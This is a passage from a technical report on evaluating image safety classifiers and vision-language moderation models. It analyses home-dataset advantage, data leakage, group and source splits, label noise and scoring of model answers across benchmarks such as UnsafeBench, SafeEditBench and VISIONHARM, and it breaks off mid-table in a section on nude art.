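GPT-4V scores so high on some outside sets that no classifier could beat it by much. It scores 0.991 on NudeNet's data, so even a perfect classifier would lead by only 0.009. LLaVA's home advantage against that set would be at least 0.118 even if LLaVA scored perfectly on it, and the observed figure is 0.132. SMID and the MultiHeaded set are more informative because GPT-4V scores below 0.6 on both.

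The mix of safe and unsafe images can also make a classifier score higher on its home set than on outside sets. According to Qu and colleagues, the NudeNet, self-harm and violent behaviour sets contain only unsafe images, while 40% of the images in UnsafeBench are unsafe. A classifier that flags too many images can score well on the all-unsafe sets because they have no safe images for it to flag wrongly.

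Suppose a trained classifier catches 80% of unsafe images and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, while a reference classifier catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. On a home set with 40% unsafe images, the trained classifier's F1 score is 0.82 and the reference's is 0.77. On an outside set with only unsafe images, the scores are 0.89 and 0.95. The trained classifier goes from 0.05 ahead to 0.06 behind, an apparent home advantage of 0.11, even though neither model's rate of catching unsafe images or wrongly flagging safe ones has changed.

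GPT-4V may well be a reference of this kind, given how many safe images it flagged in the hate category. Comparing recall and false positive rates separately solves this problem. On a test set with only unsafe images, recall equals F1 / (2 − F1), which gives 67% for the linear probe and 86% for GPT-4V on the self-harm images. The paper doesn't report the two rates separately for the home test set, so readers can't tell whether GPT-4V also catches more unsafe images there. The mix of safe and unsafe images can't fully explain why the probe falls behind, because it also falls far behind on SMID, which includes safe images.

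Changing the reference is another useful check. The published paper also reports scores for two commercial filters, Google's SafeSearch and Microsoft's image filter, which can serve as references. The table shows each trained classifier's home advantage over each reference, using plain means of the five outside sets.

| Reference | Linear probe | Prompt learning | Fine-tuned LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
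| GPT-4V | 0.223 | −0.045 | 0.101 |
| Google SafeSearch | 0.212 | −0.056 | 0.090 |
| Microsoft's filter | 0.425 | 0.156 | 0.302 |

Using Microsoft's filter as the reference makes every classifier look much more dependent on home data, because the filter has an F1 of only 0.475 on UnsafeBench, the home set, but averages 0.748 on the outside sets. The filter is meant to catch nudity and violence. The outside sets consist largely of images it is meant to catch, but UnsafeBench also includes categories such as spam and political content. A reference that doesn't cover the home categories scores low on the home set, which inflates the home advantage of any classifier compared with it.

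The difference between two trained classifiers' home advantages doesn't depend on the reference, because the reference's scores cancel out. So the linear probe's home advantage is 0.122 larger than LLaVA's in every row, and this difference is firmer evidence than any single figure in the table.

### The same training data with opposite results

Shared sources alone don't determine the size of the home advantage, since it can differ between two models trained on the same images, as it did in work by Piao and colleagues. They tested QwenGuard-7B, a VLM that Helff and colleagues fine-tuned on the LlavaGuard dataset, and trained their own VLM on the same data with reinforcement learning.

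In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce a target answer word by word, including its layout and explanation. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives a reward when the verdict matches the label, whatever the wording.

| Model | LlavaGuard test (home) | UnsafeBench | Home advantage over Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no safety training | 57.08 | 41.71 | |
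| QwenGuard-7B, supervised fine-tuning | 84.57 | 43.56 | 25.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.78 | 62.39 | −6.0 |

QwenGuard outscores Qwen2.5-7B by 27.5 points on its home test set but by only 1.9 points on UnsafeBench. The model trained with reinforcement learning outscores Qwen2.5-7B by 14.7 points on its home test set and by 20.7 points on the unfamiliar images in UnsafeBench.

QwenGuard's figure is a before-and-after comparison only if QwenGuard-7B was trained from Qwen2.5-7B. This is unclear from the name because there is also an older Qwen2-VL-7B, which scores 12 points lower than Qwen2.5-7B on SafeEditBench. An evaluator should confirm the base model on QwenGuard's download page. The base model doesn't affect the comparison between the two trained models, since the reference score again cancels out. QwenGuard is 12.8 points ahead of the other trained model on its home test set and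 18.8 points behind on UnsafeBench.

Both models had the same opportunity to memorise images and learn source cues. Supervised fine-tuning may have led to more of both, or it may have tied the model to LlavaGuard's policy and answer style, the explanation Piao and colleagues favour. Their results on UnsafeBench alone can't distinguish between these explanations, because UnsafeBench differs from LlavaGuard in both images and policy. QwenGuard might still be the better choice for an operator whose images and rules closely resemble LlavaGuard's.

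### A larger lead away from home

SafeVision's results fit a simple leakage explanation even less well. Xu and colleagues compared it with GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4V, on the home test set VISIONHARM-T and nine other sets. The table shows SafeVision's lead in points on six of the ten sets. Category accuracy counts an answer as correct only if it names the right category, while safe/unsafe accuracy ignores the category.

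| Test set | Category accuracy | Safe/unsafe accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VISIONHARM-T (home) | +8.6 | +4.5 | +2.9 |
| VISIONHARM-C | +15.5 | +11.6 | +11.1 |
| UnsafeBench | +1.1 | +3.4 | +12.2 |
| LlavaGuard | +13.7 | +6.2 | +5.1 |
| Hanging images | +10.5 | −9.2 | −4.9 |
| Weapon images | +16.1 | +2.5 | +1.3 |

SafeVision's lead in category accuracy averages 7.1 points across all nine outside sets, only 1.5 points less than its lead at home. On VISIONHARM-C, the lead is nearly twice as large as at home.

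VISIONHARM-C has 2,863 hand-labelled images. About three-quarters came from recent image generators such as Flux, so they can't be in LAION-400M, the source of SafeVision's training images. If SafeVision's lead came mainly from test images that were copies of its training images or carried marks of LAION's source websites, the lead should have shrunk on this set.

VISIONHARM-C isn't fully independent of the training data, however, because the same team defined the categories for both. GPT-4o wrongly flagged 22% of the normal images, while SafeVision flagged 3.3%. GPT-4o made roughly 330 more mistakes than SafeVision in telling safe images from unsafe ones, and the difference on the 1,359 normal images accounts for about 250 of them. SafeVision's training policy made an exception for artistic nudity, as VISIONHARM-C does, so the model may have already learned the test set's convention. The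 paper doesn't report which normal images GPT-4o flagged.

The comparison again depends on the reference model. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL-72B, two other large VLMs, SafeVision's lead is again 6 to 7 points larger on VISIONHARM-C than on the home test. Against InternVL2_5-26B, the lead is 22 points smaller on VISIONHARM-C. InternVL2_5-26B labelled most of the home test's unsafe images as safe. It recognised only 34% of the images of weapons, drugs, alcohol and tobacco, a category that makes up 47% of that test. SafeVision had learned from its training data that a cigarette counts as unsafe, which is knowledge of a policy rather than leakage.

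The choice of metric can reverse the result. Against UnsafeBench, SafeVision's home advantage is 7.5 points in category accuracy, 1.1 in safe/unsafe accuracy and −9.3 in F1. GPT-4o wrongly flagged 7% of the safe images in UnsafeBench, compared with 16% for SafeVision. But if 40% of the images were unsafe, the accuracy figures imply that GPT-4o caught only about half of the unsafe ones, compared with nearly three-quarters for SafeVision. F1 gives more weight to those extra catches than accuracy does. On the hanging images, GPT-4o correctly called 97% unsafe but often chose another category, so it scores higher than SafeVision on safe/unsafe accuracy and lower on category accuracy. Evaluators should choose the metric before seeing the results, based on what the classifier will be used for.

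An experiment with different training data gives a rough limit on the benefit of home images. Xu and colleagues trained a small VLM, InternVL2_5-2B, which scored 36.9% without safety training. Their method raised the score to 73.4% with LlavaGuard's training data and to 91.8% with VISIONHARM-T's, apparently on the VISIONHARM-T test set in each case. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore didn't require images from the home dataset. The other 18.4 points include any benefit from shared sources, along with the benefits of a matching policy and more than a hundred times as much data. The standard version of the method uses VISIONHARM-T validation images, and this reading assumes that the LlavaGuard run did not.

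### When the policy changes but the sources don't

A classifier may fail on an outside set because the images were labeled under a different policy. The cleanest test of this is to change the policy but keep the image source the same. SafeEditBench comes close, because Piao and colleagues built its pairs of original and edited pictures from LlavaGuard's test set. The original pictures come from the same source as QwenGuard's training images, so an unfamiliar source can't explain a poor result on them.

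QwenGuard-7B scores 32.76 overall on SafeEditBench, compared with 48.68 for Qwen2.5-7B and 45.59 for the model trained with reinforcement learning. Its gap with Qwen2.5-7B varies across the five policies. QwenGuard trails by 31 points under the most permissive policy, which treats every picture in the set as safe, and by 18 under the strictest, which forbids even a picture of a kiss. The gap is about 5 points under the two policies closest to ordinary social norms.

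Unusual rules therefore account for most of the shortfall, but even under the ordinary rules QwenGuard doesn't have the 27-point lead it has at home. The edited pictures may be part of the reason, since a classifier that judges a scene by its background gets one picture wrong in every pair whose labels differ. The share of such pairs in which the classifier labels both pictures correctly would measure this most directly. Piao and colleagues instead report F1, and accuracy for the policy that permits everything.

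SafeEditBench is also very small. The paper gives its size as 128 images in one place and 62 pairs, or 124 images, in another. All the accuracies reported for the most permissive policy correspond to whole numbers of images out of 118, so the test set actually used was probably slightly smaller. At that size, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 4.6 points. Testing the same pictures under five policies doesn't make the sample five times larger, because a picture that is hard to interpret may cause mistakes under several of them. The 3-point difference between Qwen2.5-7B and the reinforcement learning model could easily be chance, but QwenGuard's 16-point shortfall is less likely to be.

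In a larger experiment, Song, Xu and colleagues (*PolicyShiftGuard*, 2026) trained a classifier on written policies and tested it on images it hadn't seen. Half of the 2,000 test cases used policies from the same families as in training, and the other half used new ones. The 7B version, which started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, was right in 86.3% of cases with familiar policies and 69.9% with new ones, a drop of 16.4 points. Qwen2.5-VL-7B dropped only 3.8 points, from 54.5% to 50.7%, so the home advantage is 12.6 points. With Gemini 3 Flash as the reference, it is 24.6 points. People scored 88% with familiar policies and 90% with new ones, so the new policies weren't harder for them.

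A gap as large as QwenGuard's can therefore arise when the model has seen none of the test images and only the rules are new. Source cues may still contribute to QwenGuard's gap, but they aren't needed to explain it.

Song and colleagues also tested the models discussed above. QwenGuard-7B averaged 47.2% accuracy, Qwen2.5-VL-7B 52.6%, and the model that Piao and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning 53.4%. About half the cases were unsafe, so these scores are close to what guessing would achieve. Reinforcement learning improved performance on UnsafeBench, but evidently not the ability to follow a policy that changes from case to case.

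A test on new policies may still use images from the training sources. Song and colleagues kept the training and test images separate, but the two sets could still share sources. They also report results on UnsafeBench and SafeEditBench, which are outside tests only if none of the training images came from LAION, Lexica or the sources behind LlavaGuard. The same condition applies to benchmark scores for other models that follow written policies, such as Nemotron 3.5.

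### Categories that the training data didn't cover

An outside set may include kinds of harm that the training data left out. This gap is a limitation of the classifier, but it has nothing to do with leakage. If the developers publish results by category, an evaluator can exclude the missing categories and recalculate the home advantage.

LlavaGuard has no category for deception, political content or spam, all of which Piao and colleagues included when they tested QwenGuard on UnsafeBench. On these three categories, QwenGuard-7B has an average F1 of 13.0, compared with 26.7 for Qwen2.5-7B. On the other six, it averages 47.8 compared with 44.9, a lead of 2.9 points, which is far below its 27.5-point lead on the home test set. Dropping the three uncovered categories reduces the home advantage only from about 26 points to 25, so missing categories explain very little of it.

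Training does not consistently help on the covered categories either. QwenGuard is 27 points better than Qwen2.5-7B on shocking images and 16 points better on sexual ones, but 19 points worse on violence, which LlavaGuard covers well. The worse result on violence seems more likely to come from a difference in how the two datasets define violence than from a lack of examples.

### Errors and habits in the labels

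Random errors in the labels shrink the difference between any two classifiers. If a share e of the labels in a two-label test is wrong, and the errors have nothing to do with the classifiers' own mistakes, then

measured lead in accuracy = (1 − 2e) × true lead.

If the true lead is 20 points on every test set, the measured lead would be 19.2 points on a home set with 2% wrong labels and 14 points on an outside set with 15% wrong labels. The evaluator would find a home advantage of about 5 points that comes entirely from the extra labelling errors in the outside set.

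Label noise of this kind can shrink one classifier's lead over another but can't reverse it unless more than half the labels are wrong. It therefore can't explain why the linear probe scores higher than GPT-4V on UnsafeBench but lower on SMID.

Annotators' habits are harder to deal with than random errors. The trained classifiers could learn how UnsafeBench's annotators tended to label borderline images, while GPT-4V had only the written definitions. This alone could give the trained classifiers an advantage on their home test set.

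SMID's moral ratings are even further from a safety policy. If Qu and colleagues used the same 1,674 SMID images as Q16's developers, 57% of them were labelled "unsafe", and a classifier that flagged every image would have an F1 of 0.73. None of the classifiers they tested on SMID scored that high, not even those that contain Q16, which was trained on SMID. The low scores probably reflect the labels as much as the classifiers. The best test is to have people relabel a few hundred outside images under the home policy, without seeing the classifiers' answers, and then recalculate both leads. If the home advantage mostly disappears, the labels were the main cause.

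### Answers that the scoring program can't read

A VLM answers in writing, so a program has to turn each answer into "safe" or "unsafe". Xu and colleagues, for example, searched the answers for keywords. A model that has learned one answer format may keep using it when a new test asks for another, and the program may then count a correct judgment as a mistake.

QwenGuard also has this problem outside safety tests. Piao and colleagues show it answering a multiple-choice question about traffic with a safety assessment of the street. On BLINK, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about images, it scores 12.05, compared with 54.66 for Qwen2.5-7B. Guessing among four options would give 25, so many of its answers must have been unusable.

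The same thing probably happened in some safety tests. On SafeEditBench, the smaller QwenGuard-3B has an accuracy of 0 under the most permissive policy, where every image is safe, and an F1 of 0 under the strictest, where 59% are unsafe. A model that always answered "safe" would get 100 under the first policy, and one that always answered "unsafe" would get about 74 under the second. Scoring zero on both suggests that the program couldn't read the answers.

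The results for LLaVAGuard-34B, another model by Helff and colleagues, are suspicious for a similar reason. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, it recognised 79% of the images of weapons and drugs in VISIONHARM-T but none of the 89 images in a separate weapon set. It also missed all 544 images of hanging. It may have judged these images safe, but checking this would require reading its responses.

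The comparison also needs a rule for scoring refusals. Qu and colleagues counted a VLM's refusal to answer as "unsafe", which is reasonable for a platform that would block such images anyway. But this choice can change the home advantage, because it can raise the reference model's score on a set of only unsafe images and lower it on a set with many safe ones.

An evaluator should save every raw answer and report how many were unreadable or refusals on each test set. The evaluator can then calculate the score twice, counting all unreadable answers as "safe" the first time and "unsafe" the second, to see how much they could change the result. If the home advantage is large under one rule and close to zero under the other, the evaluator has to fix the prompt or the scoring program before drawing any conclusion about the images.

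## Rebuilding the split and the training data

Developers who find that a classifier's score on images from its own training sources is inflated can split the images again, so that the test set no longer contains images closely related to the training images. This gives a more accurate score but doesn't by itself improve the classifier. To do that, they have to change the training images so that an image's label is harder to predict from its source.

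### Splitting by group

A group split keeps related images on the same side.

1. Link any two images that are near-copies or that share a video, uploader, web page or generation prompt.
2. Treat each connected set of images as one group, including images that connect only through others.
3. Assign each whole group to either training or testing.

For step 2, a program can start with every image in its own group and merge two groups whenever it finds a link between them. The table shows an invented dataset of ten images.

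| Image | Content | Link | Label | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | street fight | frame from a video | unsafe | A |
| 2 | street fight | same video as image 1 | unsafe | A |
| 3 | street fight | cropped copy of image 2 | unsafe | A |
| 4 | concert crowd | same uploader as image 3 | safe | A |
| 5 | stabbing, AI-generated | from a prompt | unsafe | B |
| 6 | stabbing, AI-generated | same prompt as image 5 | unsafe | B |
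| 7 | kitchen knives | from a shop's page | safe | C |
| 8 | chopping board | same page as image 7 | safe | C |
| 9 | shooting | none | unsafe | D |
| 10 | dog | none | safe | E |

If a random split puts images 2 and 7 in the test set, the training set contains another frame of the same fight, a cropped copy of image 2 and a picture from the same shop page as image 7. Of the 45 ways to choose two test images from ten, 42 separate at least one group. The three pairs that keep every group together are 5 and 6, 7 and 8, and 9 and 10. Only the last pair contains both a safe and an unsafe image, so it is the best choice.

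In *Standing on Open Shoulders*, Fergus (2026) applied this procedure to 48,364 photographs from wildlife cameras. Only 38% had file names that showed which images belonged together, so Fergus also linked images with very similar embeddings or perceptual hashes. This produced 27,357 groups, of which 24,321 contained a single image.

Fergus then assigned the groups one species at a time, starting with the rarest, so that common species couldn't fill the test set first. Within each species, the smallest groups went into the validation and test sets until each set held about 10% of that species' images. The rest went into training. Developers of a safety dataset could do the same with categories of harm, and with safe and unsafe images within each category. But taking small groups first probably fills the test set with images that appear only once and leaves out widely reposted ones. If a platform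 receives many reposts, its developers should draw groups of all sizes for the test set.

New images that belong to an existing group should go on the same side of the split as that group. If a new image connected a training group to a test group, Fergus's rule was to move the image and both groups into training, although this never happened.

### Groups that are too large or too small

If the rule for matching images is too loose, a chain of matches can put unrelated images in the same group. *E-Waste-Bench* (Lobandi, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) describes a first attempt at grouping photographs of computer hardware that merged 76,558 product shots on white backgrounds into one group. In *Scoring, Not Learning* (2026), a study of retail product photographs, the largest group grew from 131 to 617 images when the permitted difference between perceptual hashes rose from two positions to six.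 Dark video frames and memes with identical black borders could cause the same problem in a safety dataset.

Fergus accepted a hash match only if the embeddings were also fairly similar. Lobandi and colleagues gave each group a central image and admitted only images close to it. Their rule prevents long chains, but it can separate two near-copies if only one is close enough to the centre. After using either method, developers should search for near-copies across the finished split.

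Links can also miss a lot of overlap. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) describes a public collection in which 569 of the 1,600 test scans had a near-duplicate among the training scans. Another 258 had no near-duplicate but came from patients who also appeared in training. Only patient records could reveal this second kind of overlap, and they were available for just part of the collection. The researchers kept the published test set, identified a clean subset of 773 scans, and used near-duplicates and patient records to separate their training and validation images.

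### How much a group split changes the score

The effect depends on the classifier. *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?* (2026) compares a random split with one that keeps all photographs of the same object on the same side. Three networks pretrained on other images each scored a macro-F1 of 100% on the random split and between 97.9% and 98.8% on unseen objects. A network trained from scratch fell from 96.9% to 81.4%. Random splits may therefore inflate the scores of a classifier like NudeNet more than those of a small one built on CLIP, although this was a single study with 4,160 images.

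The effect also depends on whether people or models labelled the test images. Under a random split, 75% of the test images in E-Waste-Bench would have had an image from the same group in the training set. Lobandi and colleagues used a group split, then returned the withheld near-copies to the training set to measure their effect. Accuracy rose by 3.0 points when models had labelled the test images, but by less than 0.1 points when people had. They attribute the difference to models tending to give near-copies the same label, right or wrong, so that a classifier that memorises one label also matches the other. VISIONHARM-T has model-made labels, so a group split may matter more for it than for a hand-labelled dataset like UnsafeBench.

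### Whole videos from different kinds of site

Pornography-800 is an early video dataset that keeps each video within a single fold. In *Content-Based Filtering for Video Sharing Social Networks*, Valle, de Avila and colleagues (2011) collected 400 pornographic and 400 ordinary videos. They divided the 800 videos into five folds and tested on each fold in turn (about 160 videos) after training on the other four (about 640).

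In *Applying deep learning to classify pornographic images and videos*, Moustafa (2015) used the same design to test image classifiers on 16,727 key frames, or about 21 per video. If those frames had been split at random, a video with 20 frames would have had a 99% chance of having frames in both the training and test sets. Whole-video folds prevent this overlap. Moustafa's best classifier labelled 94.1% of the videos correctly.

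But the pornographic videos all came from networks that host only pornography, while the ordinary ones came from general video networks. As in the video dataset by de Freitas and colleagues, a video's source therefore reveals its label, and here this is true in every fold. A classifier can learn marks of the pornography sites and use them to classify test videos that were not in its training data.

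This matters because Valle and colleagues wanted to catch pornography posted on general networks, and the dataset contains no examples of it. Such a video might carry the marks that the classifier had learned to associate with ordinary videos.

The mistakes of their best classifier suggest that it relied at least partly on content. It wrongly flagged scenes of beaches, breastfeeding and children being bathed, and it missed videos with few explicit elements. It also missed poor-quality webcam videos, which could be due to either the picture quality or unclear content. A direct test would need pornography that general networks had removed and harmless videos from the pornography networks.

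### Splitting by uploader

For *Bengal-HP_RU*, Khan, Rahman and colleagues (2026) collected 3,591 photographs of Bengali people from Wikimedia Commons, a library of free images, to train models that estimate which way a head is turned. One uploader often contributes several pictures of the same person or event, so they put all of an uploader's pictures on the same side of the split.

The researchers sorted the 296 uploaders by number of pictures and assigned the largest to training until it held 80% of the images. This put 2,876 photographs from 21 uploaders in training and left 715 from the other 275 for testing. The test therefore covers many unfamiliar uploaders, but the training images reflect the habits of only 21. The researchers don't describe checking whether two uploaders had posted the same picture, which would also require near-copy links.

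For a safety dataset, this rule could also unbalance the labels. If the largest accounts post mostly pornography, nearly all the pornography would go into the training set. The developers would need to count the safe and unsafe images on each side of the split as they assign accounts.

### Choosing between group, source and date splits

Each kind of split imitates a different situation in which people might use the classifier.

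| Split | Test images | Situation it imitates | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| By group | new scenes from familiar sources | more uploads from the same sites | large groups are hard to place |
| By source | sites, accounts or generators absent from training | a new site or image generator | categories with only one source can't be tested |
| By date | newer than all training images | use after the training data was collected | categories concentrated in one period may fall on one side |

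A group split can leave source cues in place. After Fergus's split, 16% to 18% of the held-out images still shared a camera view with a training image, though the animal was different. The wildlife classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.991 on images from its own source and correctly classified 88.8% of images from a separate archive. Because these are different metrics, the gap between them doesn't measure the drop in performance. Fergus also cites an earlier experiment by Schneider and colleagues in which accuracy fell from 95.6% at familiar camera locations to 68.7% at new ones.

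A source split removes more of the overlap but, like a leave-one-source-out test, it can't test a category that only one source supplies. *Three LiDARs, Twenty-Five Datasets* (2026) describes laser scans of 33 tree species from 25 datasets. The researchers scored a species only when another dataset still supplied training examples, so they couldn't test the 18 species that appeared in only one dataset.

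A date split is useful because memes, events and image generators change. *All Changes May Have Invariant Principles* (2026) collected 2,000 Twitter memes from 2025 and divided them by quarter because it found no usable benchmark for harmful memes that change over time. The relevant date is usually when a picture first appeared, but a crawler may record only when it downloaded the file. Reposts of old pictures belong in a test of future uploads, but developers should report results on them separately.

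Splitting images by date does not prevent the training and test sets from sharing sources. *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) compares three splits for a network that separates the colours of objects from the lighting. Its output quality was 17.65 dB with a random split of video frames, 17.28 dB when the test frames came later in the same scenes, and 16.16 dB when the scenes were new. Most of the random split's advantage over new scenes remained after the split by time because characters, materials and lighting persist within a scene.

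Date splits can also be impossible. *Environmental sensor readings in two crop disease image datasets identify the session* (2026) describes a classifier that used sensor readings recorded with photographs of crops. Keeping each series of photographs on the same side of the split lowered its macro-F1 from 0.885 to 0.653, and some of the remaining score may have come from other series taken on the same day. A date split couldn't include every class on both sides because 4 of the 25 classes had been photographed on a single date.

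### Margins of error for grouped images

Images from the same group or source tend to be right or wrong together, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated images. If every group has m images and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, then

effective number of images = number of images / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

If 1,000 unsafe test images come in groups of ten, with a correlation of ρ = 0.3 within each group, the effective number of images is 270. If they come from five sources of 200 images each, even a correlation of 0.05 within each source reduces the effective number to 91. If a classifier's recall is 80%, its standard error is 1.3 percentage points with 1,000 independent images, 2.4 with 270 and 4.2 with 91.

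Developers can estimate the uncertainty without knowing ρ. They draw whole groups at random, with replacement, recalculate the score, and repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the scores gives the margin of error. To estimate how well the classifier works on new sources, they should draw whole sources. Fergus resampled the wildlife photographs by contributor. Even with 20,212 test images, one model's lead of 2.6 points over another was not statistically significant. The method is unreliable with only three or four sources.

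### Safe and unsafe images from every source

If every source has the same share of unsafe images, an image's source no longer predicts its label. Suppose a forum supplies 9,000 unsafe and 1,000 safe images, and a photo site supplies 500 unsafe and 9,500 safe ones. If the developers discarded images to make each source half unsafe, they could keep only 3,000 of the 20,000. Collecting more safe images from the forum and more unsafe ones from the photo site would avoid this loss, but such images may be hard to find.

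In *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Breast MRI Tumor Classification via Class-Wise Dataset Mixing*, Dadrast and Usefi (2026) tested the effect of mixing sources of medical images. They first trained two networks on tumour images from one dataset and tumour-free images from another. No patient appeared in both the training set and the test set drawn from the same sources. On a third dataset, the networks classified nearly every image as a tumour, and their accuracy was only 50% and 53%.

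The researchers then added images of each label from the other dataset and trained the same networks again. Accuracy on the third dataset rose to 85% and 89%, so partial mixing can help a great deal even when the sources are still far from balanced. Based on the published counts, always guessing a source's more common label would be right for 80% of the new training images, compared with 73% for calling everything a tumour.

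Mixing may not explain all of the improvement, because it also enlarged the training set and added tumour-free images from cancer patients, which the third dataset contains too. A fairer comparison would keep the number of images fixed and include such tumour-free images in both training sets.

Giving small sources more weight leaves the labels within each source as unbalanced as before. It didn't help Fomin's text classifiers, and results for sound recordings are mixed. In *Mosquito acoustic identification at unseen recording sites* (Gong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 97.9% of the recordings came from one set of conditions. Training more often on the rest lowered accuracy under new conditions by 7.1 points with the best embeddings and raised it by 3.4 points with weak ones. Developers should compare results with and without such weighting on held-out sources.

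### Hard safe examples and general images

Hard safe examples are harmless pictures that a classifier is likely to flag. For half of the ordinary videos in Pornography-800, Valle and colleagues searched for terms such as "beach", "wrestling" and "swimming". Including these videos makes it harder for a classifier to treat bare skin as pornography, but people may not guess which pictures a model will misclassify.

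Sarridis, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Large-Scale Multimedia Datasets to Refine Content Moderation Models*, used a classifier's own false alarms instead. They trained the classifier on Pornography-2k, a larger successor to Pornography-800, and ran it on YFCC100m, a collection of 99.2 million Flickr images. They assumed that nearly all the pictures with an unsafe score above 0.8 were harmless and added them to the training data as safe examples. The original classifier also mistook a basket of eggs for pornography, with a score of 0.79, just below the cut-off. They took the additional unsafe images from NudeNet's data.

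For disturbing images, such as injuries, the researchers started with the DID dataset. A person labelled 1,000 safe and 1,000 disturbing pictures from those the classifier had flagged in YFCC100m, and a program labelled others by their similarity to these. The researchers then generated 300,000 random sets of safe images and chose the most varied one.

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
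| Pornography-2k, frames | 92.84% | 95.71% |
| Pornography-2k, videos | 96.38% | 97.70% |
| DID | 93.06% | 95.00% |
| YFCC100m, pornography classifier | 0% | 98.76% |
| YFCC100m, disturbing-image classifier | 0% | 79.49% |

The gains on Pornography-2k and DID are on test sets from the same sources as the training data. Choosing a varied set of safe images accounts for 0.56 points of the gain on DID.

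The YFCC100m test used 20% of the same pool of flagged pictures that supplied the new training examples, so its results, which look much more impressive, don't show how well the classifier handles outside data. Accuracy before retraining was 0% because the researchers tested only on pictures that the original classifier had wrongly flagged. These pictures are all supposed to be safe, so a classifier that labeled every picture safe would score 100%.

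The safe images added for the pornography classifier came from Flickr and the unsafe ones from NudeNet's data, so the classifier could also have used this new difference in source to tell them apart. The images added for the disturbing-image classifier were better chosen in this respect, because both the safe and unsafe ones came from YFCC100m. A stronger test would compare the original and retrained classifiers on a third dataset with safe and unsafe images from each source.

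A newer study, *Detecting sexually explicit content in the context of the child sexual abuse* (Gutfeter, Gajewska and Pacut, 2024), added general images to its training data but found only a small gain on test images from its own source. In its main dataset, both safe and unsafe images came from reports to a Polish hotline, and 1,206 of the 2,770 safe ones contained nudity or mild erotica. The classifier nevertheless flagged ordinary photographs from the COCO collection, including people with food near their mouths and scenes with a bed.

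The researchers next trained on COCO and adult pornography before training on the hotline images. Accuracy on the hotline images rose from 89.57% to 90.17%, or about 46 more of the 7,688 images classified correctly. Adding only the pornography lowered accuracy. A home test made up of hotline reports may not show much of the benefit of COCO images, which is to prevent false alarms on everyday photographs.

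General images in the training data help most when the test includes similar ones. In E-Waste-Bench, 21% of the test images showed none of the listed hardware parts, and leaving non-hardware images out of training lowered accuracy by 6.4 points. Removing training images from the same web pages as test images lowered it by only 0.7 points. A platform whose uploads are mostly harmless should therefore include many everyday pictures in both training and testing, preferably from the same sites as the unsafe ones.

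Developers can also make hard safe examples by editing unsafe pictures. In *SafetyPairs* (2025), adding such images to the training data improved small classifiers on withheld LlavaGuard images, though classifiers could learn to use traces of the editing as a new cue. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that VISIONHARM-T draws on a limited range of sources, which is one reason they built VISIONHARM-C for testing. Keeping a separately collected set like this out of training lets developers check whether changes to the training data help on new sources. But if they repeatedly use it to choose between training sets, they will need another outside set for the final score.

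## Deciding whether to use the classifier on a platform's own images

Even with a better train-test split and more varied training images, a classifier is still scored on images from outside the platform. Published tests show that classifiers can do much worse on kinds of images their developers hadn't planned for, such as AI-generated pictures and nude art. To decide whether to use a classifier, a platform needs to know the classifier's error rates on its own uploads and roughly how many of those uploads are unsafe.

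### Real-world and AI-generated images

Qu and colleagues tested their eight classifiers separately on the two halves of UnsafeBench. The table gives the F1 scores for sexual images, which every classifier except Q16 covers. SD_Filter is the safety filter that comes with Stable Diffusion, and InstructBLIP is an open VLM.

| Classifier | Images used to train it as a classifier | Real-world images | AI-generated images | Change |
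|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD_Filter | not given | 0.833 | 0.727 | −0.106 |
| NSFW_Detector | real-world | 0.783 | 0.678 | −0.105 |
| NudeNet | real-world | 0.650 | 0.596 | −0.054 |
| MultiHeaded | AI-generated | 0.692 | 0.815 | +0.123 |
| GPT-4V | none (prompted) | 0.866 | 0.827 | −0.039 |
| InstructBLIP | none (prompted) | 0.796 | 0.757 | −0.039 |
| LLaVA | none (prompted) | 0.674 | 0.866 | +0.192 |

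Classifiers seem to do best on the kind of image they were trained on. MultiHeaded, the only one trained on AI-generated images, trails NSFW_Detector by 0.091 on real-world images and leads it by 0.137 on AI-generated ones. If the two halves of UnsafeBench differed only in difficulty, both classifiers should do worse on the harder half.

But the two halves differ in ways unrelated to training. The three prompted VLMs were not trained specifically as image safety classifiers, and their scores still changed by −0.039 to +0.192. NudeNet's drop is only 0.015 larger than GPT-4V's, so it is weak evidence that NudeNet has a particular problem with AI-generated images.

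Q16's results give a clearer reason not to attribute score changes to the training data. Its developers trained it only on photographs. Between real-world and AI-generated images, its F1 falls from 0.641 to 0.336 for hateful images but rises from 0.630 to 0.836 for shocking images. Of its nine category scores, five fall and four rise, and GPT-4V's score moves in the same direction in all nine categories. Most of these changes therefore probably come from differences in the test images, such as the share of unsafe images in each category.

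Qu and colleagues looked at which AI-generated images the classifiers got wrong. Many were in an artistic style, and others were grids of four or nine small pictures. To test whether these features caused the mistakes, the researchers took 20 sexual and 20 violent images from LAION-5B that were realistic and correctly classified. They used Stable Diffusion to redraw each one as an oil painting at six strengths, and turned each into grids of 2 × 2, 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 smaller images. They then discarded images whose content had changed, which left 17 originals and 153 variants, nine per original.

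NudeNet, NSFW_Detector and Q16 generally made more mistakes as the painting style got stronger and the grids got finer. The experiment had too few originals to show how large the effect is. Even if all 17 are pooled, each counts for about six percentage points. The researchers also chose originals that the classifiers had labelled correctly, so the scores could only fall. Some may have been borderline images that the classifiers would have mislabelled after almost any change. A grid also makes the unsafe content smaller, so a useful control would have been to shrink each picture and place it on a plain background.

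### Nude art

In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) tested three open classifiers (NudeNet, Yahoo's OpenNSFW2 and Private Detector, from the dating app Bumble) on art that social media platforms had removed. The campaign group Don't Delete Art supplied 143 contemporary works by almost 80 artists. The researchers added nudes from WikiArt and recent pornographic pictures from Reddit. The table shows the share of each set that the classifiers flagged.

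| Images | Number | NudeNet | OpenNSFW2 | Private Detector |
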